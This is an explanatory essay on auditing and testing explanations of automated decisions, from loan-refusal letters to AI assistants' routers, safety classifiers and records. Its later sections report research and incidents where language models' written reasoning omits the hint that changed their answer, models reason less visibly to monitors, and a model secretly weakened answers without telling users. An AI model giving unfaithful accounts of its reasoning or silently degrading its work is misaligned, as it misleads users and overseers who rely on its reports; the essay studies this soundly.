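The writer should first check whether the missing fact would fit. "We read your monthly income as €2,400" is shorter and more useful than a notice that the letter doesn't show the income figure. A notice is for facts that the service can't include because they are secret, too long or unknown. A notice doesn't replace information that the law requires the service to give.

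In the loan service's letters, the rule works out like this:

| Omitted part | Could it matter to this user? | What the letter needs |
|---|---|---|
| How the document reader recognises digits | No, if they can see the income figure | Nothing |
| Whether it read the income correctly | Yes, for anyone with a low score | A notice that a program read the figure and may have made a mistake |
| The payment history behind the score | Yes, if it contains a missed payment that may be wrong | The relevant entry, or a notice that says how to get it |
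| What triggered a fraud alert | Yes, for the 120 people the filter refused | A notice, because the rules are secret |

Almost anything could matter to someone, so the writer has to weigh how likely and how serious the effect is. Of the 880 people with low scores last month, 180 (about one in five) had their income misread. If the notice takes five seconds to read, all 880 people together spend 73 minutes reading it. That is well worth it if even one of them sends in a clearer scan and gets the loan, instead of spending a year paying off debts. By contrast, suppose a program that converts photos to a standard format causes one in 100,000 of these refusals. At 880 letters a month, a notice about it would reach one affected person roughly every nine years.

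A rare effect can still justify a notice if the service can identify the users it affects. For example, only the 120 people the fraud filter refused need to see a notice that the service won't reveal what triggered their alert.

Under the rule, the writer has to find the gaps, whereas the tutoring program relied on students to notice them and press the "I would have liked to know more" button.

### Four ways to word it

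Suppose an applicant's record contains a missed payment, and the letter mentions only the low income. The service could deal with the omission in four ways:

| Wording | Example | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | "Your income counted most against you." | Nothing about other causes |
| General disclaimer | "Other factors may also have affected the decision." | There may be more, but they have to guess what |
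| Named omission | "This letter does not show the payment history we used." | What to ask for, but not why they should |
| Named omission with its effect | "This letter does not show the payment history we used. A payment wrongly recorded as missed could have lowered your score, so ask us for a copy and check it." | What to check, why, and what to do |

Facebook uses the general disclaimer. It protects the company from the accusation that it presented one reason as the only one, but it gives the applicant nothing to act on. Naming the omission is much better, although many people won't see why they should ask for their payment history. The last version is the longest, at 30 words compared with 8 for the disclaimer, but only it helps applicants decide whether they have something to contest.

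Readers who are told about one omission may assume that it's the only one. If the letter also leaves out how much the applicant's debts counted, it would be safer to write "The main thing this letter does not show is your payment history." The named omission should also be relevant to the reader. An applicant with no missed payments on record doesn't need to look for one recorded by mistake, just as Facebook's users didn't need to hear about a location that nobody had selected.

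When the service has to keep something secret, it can still describe the effect: "We can't tell you what triggered the fraud alert, because that would help fraudsters. Alerts are sometimes wrong, and you can ask a member of staff to review yours." The second sentence matters more, because without it an honest applicant learns only that the service won't answer the question.

Sometimes it is most helpful to tell users that nothing is missing. The participants in the music experiment couldn't tell that their list of features was complete, so such a notice could have helped them. Similarly, "We calculate your score only from your income, debts and payment history" would stop applicants from guessing that their age or neighbourhood counted. But the writer has to be sure that no other information is used.

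This comparison is based on reasoning and on the problems with Facebook's notice. No experiment seems to have tested the four wordings against each other.

### What notices cost

Few experiments have tested notices of any kind with people who aren't experts. The online study behind *Explanation Navigator* comes closest.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a different kind of warning, about a model's weaknesses. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a score for the risk of melanoma, a score for reliability and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Beforehand, participants got one of five introductions. Four groups saw either no examples, examples of confident predictions, examples of unconfident ones, or both. The fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating,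 blurring or brightening a photo could change the result a lot.

The researchers examined how closely people's trust matched the system's actual performance. Only the warning in the introductions reliably affected this match, and only for ratings of individual cases, not for trust in the system as a whole. The set of 15 cases people happened to see explained much more of the variation than the introduction they got. A warning at the start may therefore have a limited effect on people who then use a system repeatedly. Someone who gets a single letter from a lender has no such experience, so the wording of the letter may matter more, but the study can't show whether it does.

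Loss of trust is sometimes useful. If an applicant reads that a program may have misread the income figure, they may trust it less and check it, which is the purpose of the notice. Omitting such a notice can also reduce trust later. The children in the toy experiment rated the teacher lower because they knew what the teacher had left out, and applicants who discover a misread payslip themselves may well react the same way.

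Clutter is a more serious problem because every notice draws attention away from the facts in the letter. Readers who see the same disclaimer under every decision will probably learn to skip it. The students in the tutoring study paid much less attention to an automatic explanation after the first three times. General disclaimers are the easiest to ignore because they are the same for everyone, which is another reason to avoid them. One or two specific notices are more likely to be noticed, if they are placed next to the statements they qualify. If a letter seems to need five notices, the writer has probably left out too much.

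A company may also find it cheaper to warn people about a problem than to solve it. With its notice about misread payslips, the loan service asks 880 people to do the checking, and some of them won't. The service should still send the notice, but it should also get a better document reader, or at least have staff reread the payslip before refusing anyone a loan.

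## Testing whether the explanation is good enough

A writer who follows all the advice so far still won't know whether a particular letter works. To find out, the writer can compare the letter with the system, then check what readers believe after reading it, and finally what they can do with it.

The explanation's accuracy has to be checked first, because testing readers on a false text only measures how well they have learned something false. Readers can't do this check themselves, since they can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, warn against confusing plausibility with correctness, because an explanation that looks odd may accurately describe an odd model. They reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced methods for explaining AI models. A third of the papers offered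 only examples as evidence that their method worked, and just 22% included a study with users.

### Checking the text against the system

A claim audit starts by splitting the explanation into claims that can each be true or false. For example, "Your score was 540, and you needed 600" contains two claims. For each one, the auditor works out which record or rerun of the system could show it to be false, then checks the claim in the cases where the service uses it.

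An auditor can look up a score in seconds, but checking the claim "Your income counted most against you" takes longer because the answer depends on which other applicants the person is compared with. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a US regulator's official commentary on the rules for refusing credit, accepts a comparison with either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. The two comparisons can rank different factors first, so the auditor should use the one named in the letter.

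If a program picks the reasons, the auditor can also scramble the model's internal settings and see whether the explanations change, a check that Nauta and colleagues include in their review. If the loan service scrambled its risk model and the letters still listed the same reasons, those reasons could not be coming from the model. If the reasons do change, that doesn't prove they are right.

Suppose the service sent the same notice to all 1,000 people it refused last month, and income was the main reason for every low score. The notice reads: "We refused you because your risk score was too low, mainly due to the income we have for you." It is true for 880 people and false for the 120 the fraud filter refused, so its soundness is 88%.

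The 880 include the 180 people whose payslips the service misread. The notice is true for them, because the income "we have for you" really was too low, but it doesn't mention the component that made the mistake. Weighted coverage takes account of this. It is the share of results for which the explanation names the component that decided them:

weighted coverage = Σ (wᵢ × cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of refusals that component i decided, and cᵢ is the share of those refusals in which the letter names component i. The risk model decided 70% of the refusals, the document reader 18% and the fraud filter 12%. The letter names only the risk model, so its weighted coverage is 0.70 × 1 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.12 × 0 = 70%. Without the weights, coverage would be 33% whether the letter named only the risk model or only the fraud filter.

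The service can improve the notice in two steps:

| Version of the letter | Soundness | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the notice about the risk score | 88% | 70% |
| The 120 people the filter refused get a letter naming the filter instead | 100% | 82% |
| Everyone else also sees "A program read your monthly income as €2,400" | 100% | 100% |

To calculate weighted coverage, the auditor has to decide which component was responsible for each refusal. The replacement tests counted the 180 misread cases twice, under both the document reader and the risk model. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traces a wrong final answer in a chain of three language models to the earliest model whose mistake no later model repaired. By this rule, the document reader was responsible for the 180 cases. The rule requires a known right answer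 at every stage, which a risk score doesn't have, so the auditor assigns the other refusals to the component whose output blocked the application.

*Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) tested a chain of eight AI agents, each of which worked on the previous one's output. It concedes that none of the results its users saw can be traced to a single agent, and that its claims should be about the whole chain.

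### What the figures hide

With a soundness of 88%, the notice is entirely false for 120 people and entirely true for the rest, so the service should report soundness separately for each group. It should also focus on the soundness of the worst claim, because averaging over claims makes the problem even harder to see. If the letter also contained three sentences that are always true, such as the date of the application, the average soundness of its four claims would be 97%, but the same 120 people would still get a false reason.

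A letter can have full weighted coverage and still leave some people unaware of what happened. With the third version of the letter, the 180 people still have to notice for themselves that the income figure is wrong. The measure also doesn't account for depth, since a letter gets the same credit for naming the fraud filter whether or not it explains how to ask for a review. If an applicant had both a low score and a fraud alert, the auditor should give credit only if the letter names both.

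The figures also depend on how well the service detects its own mistakes. A service that never rereads payslips would attribute all 880 low scores to the risk model and calculate a weighted coverage of 88% for the original notice.

A letter can score poorly on weighted coverage and still satisfy a legal standard. The CFPB commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and bars lenders that use a scoring system from leaving out a principal reason. The original notice fails this standard for the 120, but "income" would probably be an acceptable reason for the 180, because the lender did consider the misread income and the commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

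Published measures overlap with the claim audit, but their names can be confusing. One measure of completeness in *Explainability Fact Sheets* is the share of cases to which an explanation applies, which would make the notice's completeness 88%. The paper defines soundness as agreement between the explanation's outputs and the model's, which suits surrogate models better than letters.

Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation, which they call "Co-12" because all the names begin with "Co". Two of them, correctness and completeness, match soundness and completeness in the Kulesza papers. They divide completeness into how much of the system's internal reasoning an explanation describes and how well it reproduces the system's outputs. A surrogate that matched every decision of the loan service would reproduce its outputs perfectly even if it had nothing resembling a fraud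 filter. Weighted coverage comes closer to measuring how much of the internal reasoning is described, which researchers often judge without numbers. They recommend combining several measures, since none covers all twelve properties.

### Checking what users now believe

The simplest way to find out what readers believe is to ask them to explain the decision in their own words. In the music experiment, Kulesza and colleagues scored such answers by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. Participants could get credit for naming a feature that the recommender used, saying that it combined several features, or describing how it found artists through similar listeners. Naming a feature it didn't use or describing the process wrongly counted as incorrect. Each type of statement counted at most once per song. Two researchers independently scored the same two transcripts and agreed on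 83% of the codes before one of them scored the rest.

Suppose a refused applicant says, "My income was too low, there's a separate fraud check, and they don't like my neighbourhood." If the service doesn't use the neighbourhood, two of these statements are correct and one is incorrect, for a score of 1. Subtracting incorrect statements penalises people who list everything they can think of. But someone with four correct and four incorrect statements gets the same score as someone who says nothing, so the tester should report both counts. Expressions of uncertainty belong in a separate count, as in the music experiment, because an applicant who says "I don't know what the fraud check looks at" has understood the letter correctly.

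Open questions reveal only what people happen to mention, but the test that Kulesza and colleagues wrote for the email program EluciDebug deliberately covers each part of the mechanism. Participants saw three short messages about swimming and tennis and were told that the program had learned only from these. They then had to say which topic the program would choose for each of 12 new messages, and why.

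The researchers wrote each message so that a single factor decided the result. The factor was an obvious word, a less obvious word that happened to appear in the earlier messages, or the number of messages in each folder. A participant who understood only the obvious words could not get full marks. The grader ignored the chosen topic because participants could guess it. The grader gave two points for a correct reason and one for a partly correct reason, up to a total of 24, without knowing which version of the program a participant had used.

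The separate scores were more informative than the total, which hid how few people understood the role of folder size. For the loan service, a tester could write four cases for each of the three components, which also gives a maximum of 24 points. The cases might look like this:

| What the participant sees | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A payslip for €3,400 and a letter that gives the income as €2,400 and the score as 540 | What might have gone wrong? | The program misread the payslip |
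| A payslip for €2,400, and a letter with the same income, a score of 540 and no fraud alert | Why did the service refuse this person? | The score was too low, mainly because of income |
| A letter that gives a score of 650 and mentions a fraud alert | Would a higher income have helped? | No, because the fraud filter refused the application |
| The same letter | What triggered the alert? | The letter doesn't say |

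The last question has its own score because it tests whether people recognise a gap, as the paired statements about the health system did. Without such questions, a reader who confidently fills every gap could get full marks.

Some participants should answer without having seen the letter, or after reading the old version. Most people already know that lenders care about income, so a correct answer doesn't show that they learned it from the letter.

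A recent experiment supports grading people's reasons as well as their predictions. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The AI classified each line by whether one stretch of it contained a peak or a valley, and a highlight was supposed to mark that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 more lines. In the group with fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 predictions right, but only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern. Some of the other 11 may have understood it without being able to put it into words, but a person who has to write a complaint needs to state the reason.

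### Checking what users can do

Prediction is the easiest ability to test. The tester shows people new applications and asks whether the service would approve them. The mix of cases matters, as it does when testing a surrogate, because someone who always answers "approved" shouldn't get a high score. Baer and colleagues used equal numbers of both classes, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

They also varied the accuracy of the highlights by shifting them to overlap the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The four groups averaged 69%, 63%, 54% and 53% correct predictions, respectively. The two lowest groups did little better than guessing, and the result for 85% was too uncertain to show whether a small error does harm. These results can't be used to judge a loan notice with a soundness of 88% as nearly good enough, because every highlight in a group was off by the same amount, whereas the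 notice is completely wrong for some people.

Correction means finding a mistake and fixing it. In the EluciDebug study, Kulesza and colleagues measured it by dividing the improvement in the program's accuracy by the number of corrections a participant made. People who understood the program better tended to end up with more accurate versions of it, but the correlation was fairly weak (0.28), so a good score on the belief test can't replace a test of correction.

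For the loan letter, participants could read a letter and a payslip and decide whether to report a problem. Half of the payslips should match the letter, because people who report a problem every time haven't understood the letter either.

Contesting a decision requires more than understanding it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. "You would have passed with an income of €2,700" helps someone plan a new application but gives no reason to think the old decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that common methods, including LIME and what-if explanations like this one, can point to an error somewhere among similar cases but don't give enough grounds to overturn a decision.

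*Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes several ways that contesting a decision can fail. People may get no reason, a reason without evidence, or evidence with nowhere to take it. A test can check for all three by having participants read a letter, write an appeal and say where they would send it. An employee who handles real appeals then judges whether each appeal would be enough to reopen the case. An applicant whose payslip was misread should attach it. An applicant whom the fraud filter refused can't argue about the trigger, so they should ask for a person to review the case.

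After sending the letter, the service can compare these results with what applicants do. If staff estimate from a sample that the program misreads 180 payslips a month, but only 20 people report a misreading, the letter works for about one in nine of the people who most need it.

### Why satisfaction ratings are not enough

Many companies would instead ask customers whether the explanation was helpful. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested how informative such ratings are. Its 189 participants practised choosing the best age for people to start claiming a US Social Security pension. A third got useful explanations, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third got empty ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The rest got none.

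In a later test without help, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had received empty ones. People without explanations missed by 2.9 years, so the empty explanations were no better than none. But the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent.

Asking people whether the explanations helped them understand was slightly more informative. People who did well on the test gave higher ratings, but the ratings accounted for only about 10% of the variation in errors and didn't reliably distinguish useful explanations from empty ones.

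Ratings may be least reliable when an explanation is wrong. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 37% of the people shown the least accurate highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did barely better than guessing. Ratings were related to how well people did only when the highlights were fully correct, and then not strongly. A company that hasn't checked its text against the system therefore can't tell whether good ratings reflect understanding. Ratings can still show whether people find a letter irritating or too long, so they are worth collecting alongside the other tests.

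### Signs that an explanation has failed

Readers' answers often show what is wrong with the text. If readers mention information that the system doesn't have, as every participant in the music experiment did, the letter should state which information the system uses and that it uses nothing else.

Other readers treat one factor as the whole reason. In the music experiment, a participant given the most sound and complete explanations noticed that a song's loudness was very low and concluded, "that's why [it was recommended]". If loan applicants do this with income, the letter should name a second factor or mention that other factors counted.

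In a system with several components, the most serious sign of a poor explanation is that readers can't say which part decided. They may pick the last one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gave people a story about an AI system in which a language model planned a theft from bank accounts and a tool carried it out. When the user had only asked the system to obtain money, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the planner, by 78 to 69 on average. When the user had ordered the theft, the difference was smaller and not significant. The theft story is very different from a loan letter, but applicants may similarly blame the risk score for an earlier mistake by the document reader. If so, the letter should start with the income figure and say that a program read it.

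Some readers only repeat the explanation. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 23 of the 200 participants described the highlighting but not the line underneath. An applicant has the same problem if they can recite "my score was 540" but can't say what the score measures.

A few readers are enough to find the most common failures. If a third of readers misunderstand a sentence, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five testers will too. If one in ten does, the chance is only 41% with five testers and 88% with 20. Comparing two versions of a letter takes many more people. Baer and colleagues needed about 50 per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of nine percentage points.

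### When to test again

An unchanged explanation can become false when the system changes. Suppose the service makes its fraud filter stricter, so that it refuses 300 people a month instead of 120, while the other refusals stay the same. The soundness of the original notice would drop from 88% to 75%, and its weighted coverage from 70% to 59%.

The service should therefore repeat the claim audit before it puts a changed component into use. It should also run the audit every few months, because the mix of applicants can change even if the system doesn't. Much of the audit can run automatically on the log, but somebody still has to reread a sample of payslips.

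Tests with readers cost more, and not every change requires them. If a new document reader makes fewer mistakes but the letter stays the same and remains true, the earlier results still hold. If the risk model starts using the length of people's employment, the statement "We calculate your score only from your income, debts and payment history" becomes false. The service then has to rewrite it and test how readers interpret the new version. A new component always requires new questions because the old test has none about it.

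*Explainability Fact Sheets* recommends numbering each version of a fact sheet so that people know when it has changed. The loan service could do the same for its letters and record which versions of the three components each letter describes. An employee handling an appeal in June could then see whether the explanation sent in March accurately described the system that made the decision.

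## Assistants built around a language model

The loan service has three components and produces no descriptions of them. An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, can have seven or more, and users can ask it why it gave an answer. The reply usually sounds sensible but may not describe the system accurately, so a writer who wants a sound explanation has to rely mostly on the components' records.

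### From the question to the answer

At the centre of an assistant is a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A question may pass through these parts, in roughly this order:

1. The *router* chooses which of several models will answer. In mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the fast "Instant" setting could hand a complex question to a model that reasons at more length.
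2. *Hidden instructions*, also known as the system prompt, are text that the company puts in front of the user's question. In January 2026, OpenAI changed these instructions to make one of its models more conversational, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record.
3. *Memory* supplies facts about the user and passages from earlier chats.
4. *Retrieval* searches the web or the user's files and gives the model the text it finds.
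5. *Tools* do what the model can't do by writing, such as running a calculation.
6. The *language model* writes an answer from everything it has received.
7. *Safety classifiers* are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. They can block an answer or pass the request to another model.

In real systems, the model may search, read and search again before it answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web results, and can stop an answer midway.

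Some components run outside the conversation. In January 2026, OpenAI began using signals such as account age and the times of day an account is active to estimate whether each user is under 18. An adult misclassified as under 18 gets extra safeguards, and nothing they typed in the chat explains why. OpenAI lets users check whether these safeguards apply to them.

Two products can share a model and still behave differently. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In most Claude apps, when the cybersecurity classifiers flag a question to Fable, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams can apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity work. An explanation that covered only the model would be identical for both products and would leave out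 the safeguards that make them behave differently.

### What the records show

Each part can record what it did, and a writer can turn these records into sentences that somebody else can check. The records also have limits:

| Question | Record that answers it | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | The model's name, stored with the answer | Whether another model would have answered differently |
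| Which sources did the assistant fetch? | The log of searches and opened pages | Whether the model used them |
| Which tool ran? | The tool's input and output | Why the model chose it |
| Did a filter step in? | The classifier's decision | Whether the decision was right |

The list of sources should come from the retrieval log, because the links a model writes into its answer can include a page it never opened or leave out one it relied on. An assistant can list the past chats it used in the same way. Since January 2026, any past chat that ChatGPT uses to answer a question from a Plus or Pro subscriber appears as a source that the user can open.

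Records can mislead when their labels are vague. ChatGPT's menu offers thinking levels such as "Instant" and "Medium", and OpenAI tells business customers that the model behind "Instant" can change. In 2026, a user who had chosen GPT-5.5 to keep costs down complained about such a change on OpenAI's forum (ShaggyBeats, in *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*). Every level above the lowest now ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A record that said "You used Medium" would still have been true, but it would no longer have identified the model.

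An assistant can change while its exact model name stays the same. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings and accidentally reduced it at a third, "Extended". It restored that setting on 4 February. During those 25 days, a record that read "GPT-5.2 Thinking, Extended" would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have helped a user who got shallower answers find the cause.

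### Asking the model why

When a user asks why the assistant gave an answer, the model reads the conversation so far and writes an explanation, as it would respond to any other question. It doesn't look up a log of its own calculations. The explanation may be right, but nothing in the process ensures that it is.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which should be better evidence of how they reached the answer than an account written afterwards. However, users can't always see this reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 block requests to repeat it word for word, because competitors could use it to train their own models. Anthropic still allows questions like "why did you do that?", but the model answers with a new account instead of the original reasoning.

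Researchers test a model's explanation of its answer by changing something in the question, checking whether the answer changes, and then seeing whether the explanation mentions the change. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested two models of that period this way, using two kinds of bias. In one test, the models first saw sample questions whose correct option was always (A), and this made them favour (A) on new questions. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the cause of the bias.

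*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, repeated the idea with models that reason before answering:

1. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question and noted the answer.
2. They asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a different option.
3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the option in the hint.
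4. They checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so users can't take length as a sign of honesty.

An account that omits the hint is incomplete. It is also unsound if it presents other considerations as the reason for the answer, and a user would read it that way. Because the hints were artificial and both models are now old, the percentages are weak evidence of how often today's assistants leave out a cause. But the results show that a detailed, fluent account can omit what changed the answer.

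In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and combining them gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which clearly doesn't match what they traced. However, the tracing method itself relies on a surrogate model, and it gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

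There is some evidence that a language model's self-reports can depend on what is happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. That is too unreliable to be a basis for telling users why they got an answer.

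In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This weakens a possible defence of written reasoning, that a model has to work through a hard problem step by step, so the steps must reflect how it reached the answer.

Users can't easily notice any of this. Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that people fill gaps in explanations of language models with their own understanding of language, which differs from how the models process it. Their position paper concerns older methods, such as highlighting influential words, but the danger seems greater when the explanation is fluent prose. They conclude that explanations must be complete. However, a few true sentences from the records needn't mislead anyone, as long as they aren't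 presented as the model's reasons.

### One wrong answer, explained twice

Suppose the loan service gives refused applicants 60 days to request a review. On day 20, an applicant asks an assistant how long the review period is. It answers "14 days", so they give up. They later learn that the answer was wrong and ask the assistant why it said 14.

The model might reply, "Lenders usually allow 14 days for a review, so I gave you the standard period." The applicant can check the claim about lenders but not the claim about why the model gave that answer. In this invented case, the second claim is false, and it leads the applicant to conclude wrongly that the assistant knows too little about lending.

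The provider's records show something else:

| Part | What it recorded |
|---|---|
| Router | Sent the question to the fast model |
| Hidden instructions | Asked for short answers |
| Memory | Supplied one note, that the user had applied for a loan |
| Retrieval | Ran one search and opened one page, a forum post from 2022 that gives a limit of 14 days |
| Tools | No others ran |
| Model | Wrote "14 days" |
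| Safety classifiers | Did not step in |

The provider can use these to write, "Before answering, the assistant opened one web page, a forum post from 2022 that gives a limit of 14 days. It did not open the loan service's own website." Both sentences are true, and the applicant can see what probably went wrong and where to look for the right figure.

The provider can't yet write "The mistake came from the forum post", because the log shows only that the assistant opened it. To find out, the provider can run a replacement test on the page. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one rerun isn't enough. With 20 runs for each version, the results might be:

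| Page given to the model | Answered 14 days | Answered 60 days | Gave no figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post from 2022 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| No page | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| The loan service's current page | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The provider can now blame the page, but only if each run starts in a new conversation and uses the same model. Within one conversation, the model could copy its earlier answer. If the router could send some runs to a stronger model, nobody could tell whether the page or the model had made the difference.

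The test doesn't explain why the assistant opened a forum post. Perhaps the fast model stops at the first search result. The provider could repeat the whole search with the slower model. If that model opened the official page in 18 of 20 runs, the router's choice of the fast model would have contributed to the mistake too. The explanation should then include the router, since the applicant can influence its choice: "For deadlines, choose a higher thinking level or ask the assistant to check the official website."

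The memory note and the safety classifiers made no difference here, so the explanation can leave them out. An applicant without access to the records can still do a rough version of the test by pasting the official page into a new chat and asking again.

### ChatGPT's invisible switches

In August and September 2025, ChatGPT's users had neither good records nor a reliable self-report. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5 in ChatGPT, launched on 7 August, was a system of models with a router that switched to deeper reasoning when needed. OpenAI had disclosed what the router did in general, but users couldn't easily see what it had done with their own question.

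Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after GPT-5's launch that its router had been out of action for part of the previous day and "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). People who found GPT-5 disappointing on launch day may have been disappointed because the router was broken, and an explanation of the model alone, however accurate, would not have helped them.

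The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI had also removed its older models from the menu with no notice period (Willison, 2025). Some users had built their work around those models, and others had become attached to the personality of one of them, GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a widespread sense that the invisible router sent everything to cheaper, weaker models. Users could not check this. A label on each answer would at least have shown them which model they were getting.

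Within days, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and gave paying users GPT-4o back. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* adds that users could see which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. This information was sound, but only people who thought to look there would find it.

In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT was again switching models, even when they had chosen one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety router, which could pass a message to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 when the conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". According to The Decoder, an earlier OpenAI blog post had presented this kind of routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". That description therefore covered only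 part of what the router did.

Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when asked, so users had to suspect a switch before they could learn of one this way. The answer was also a self-report, which is reliable only if the software supplies the model's name. Because the router chose a model for each message, the question "Which model are you?" might be answered by a different model from the one that had answered the earlier emotional message.

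Many users and experts welcomed the safety measures, but others felt that OpenAI was treating adults like children, according to the news story *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and reports that nobody could turn the routing off. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user asked OpenAI to state what triggers a switch, document when and why it happens, make the interface clear, and let users lock a chat to one model. All of these requests except the lock were for a better explanation rather than a change to the routing.

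OpenAI changed the routing more than its explanation of it. On 3 October, it began sending sensitive messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which it said handled them as well as the slower model. ChatGPT still named the active model only when asked. On 11 December, OpenAI stopped switching Free and Go users to the reasoning model automatically, "to maximize choice". It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time announcing the change two weeks ahead.

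By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Instant could again switch to a reasoning model automatically, and ChatGPT didn't always show the switch when the reasoning was brief. By late November 2026, most paying users chose how long the model should think, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists exceptions. Business customers have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically, and users who reach a usage limit may continue with another model. The page doesn't mention the routing of emotional conversations, so users can't tell from it whether that still happens.

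### What users see when a request is rerouted

Anthropic had a similar dispute in June 2026. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it announced that Opus 4.8 would answer requests that its classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). It promised to tell users whenever this happened. But Fable's 319-page system card, a document about its safety, described another safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, it would weaken its answers without telling users.

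A user who read only the announcement would have assumed that a fallback always came with a notice. The 319-page system card corrected that impression, but very few people read a document that long. Researchers objected that secretly weakening the model could distort their evaluations of it. Anthropic apologised and promised visible fallbacks to Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer (2026). The article describes the hidden safeguard as a protection against distillation.

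WinBuzzer also notes that the change has a drawback, since people can probe visible safeguards more easily, much as forgers can learn from the loan service's letters about fraud alerts. Still, secretly weakening an answer is worse than leaving out a reason, because the user may rely on the answer without knowing that a better one existed.

Providers now show more, though not all in the same way:

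| Event | What users see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's safety router, September 2025 | Nothing, unless they ask which model is active | Ask, but not turn it off |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, suspects misuse for hacking, April 2026 | A notice in the program, and the model's name in the logs for developers | Report a mistake or apply for trusted access |
| ChatGPT runs an extra safety check, late 2026 | A notice of the check | Narrow the request, give feedback or contact support |
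| A Claude classifier triggers a fallback, late 2026 | A notice of the switch and a label with the model that answered | Edit the message, switch back or turn off automatic switching |

The row on Codex comes from a blog post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). The developer logs matter because people can check the notice against them.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that seeing the notice doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules. That sentence prevents a likely false conclusion, and it would be more useful in the notice than on a help page.

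Claude's notice of a model switch does most of what an omission notice should, since a switch could change how much users trust the answer and what they do next. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation, so the label matters even more than the notice. Someone who misses the notice can still see from the label on a later answer that Fable didn't write it.

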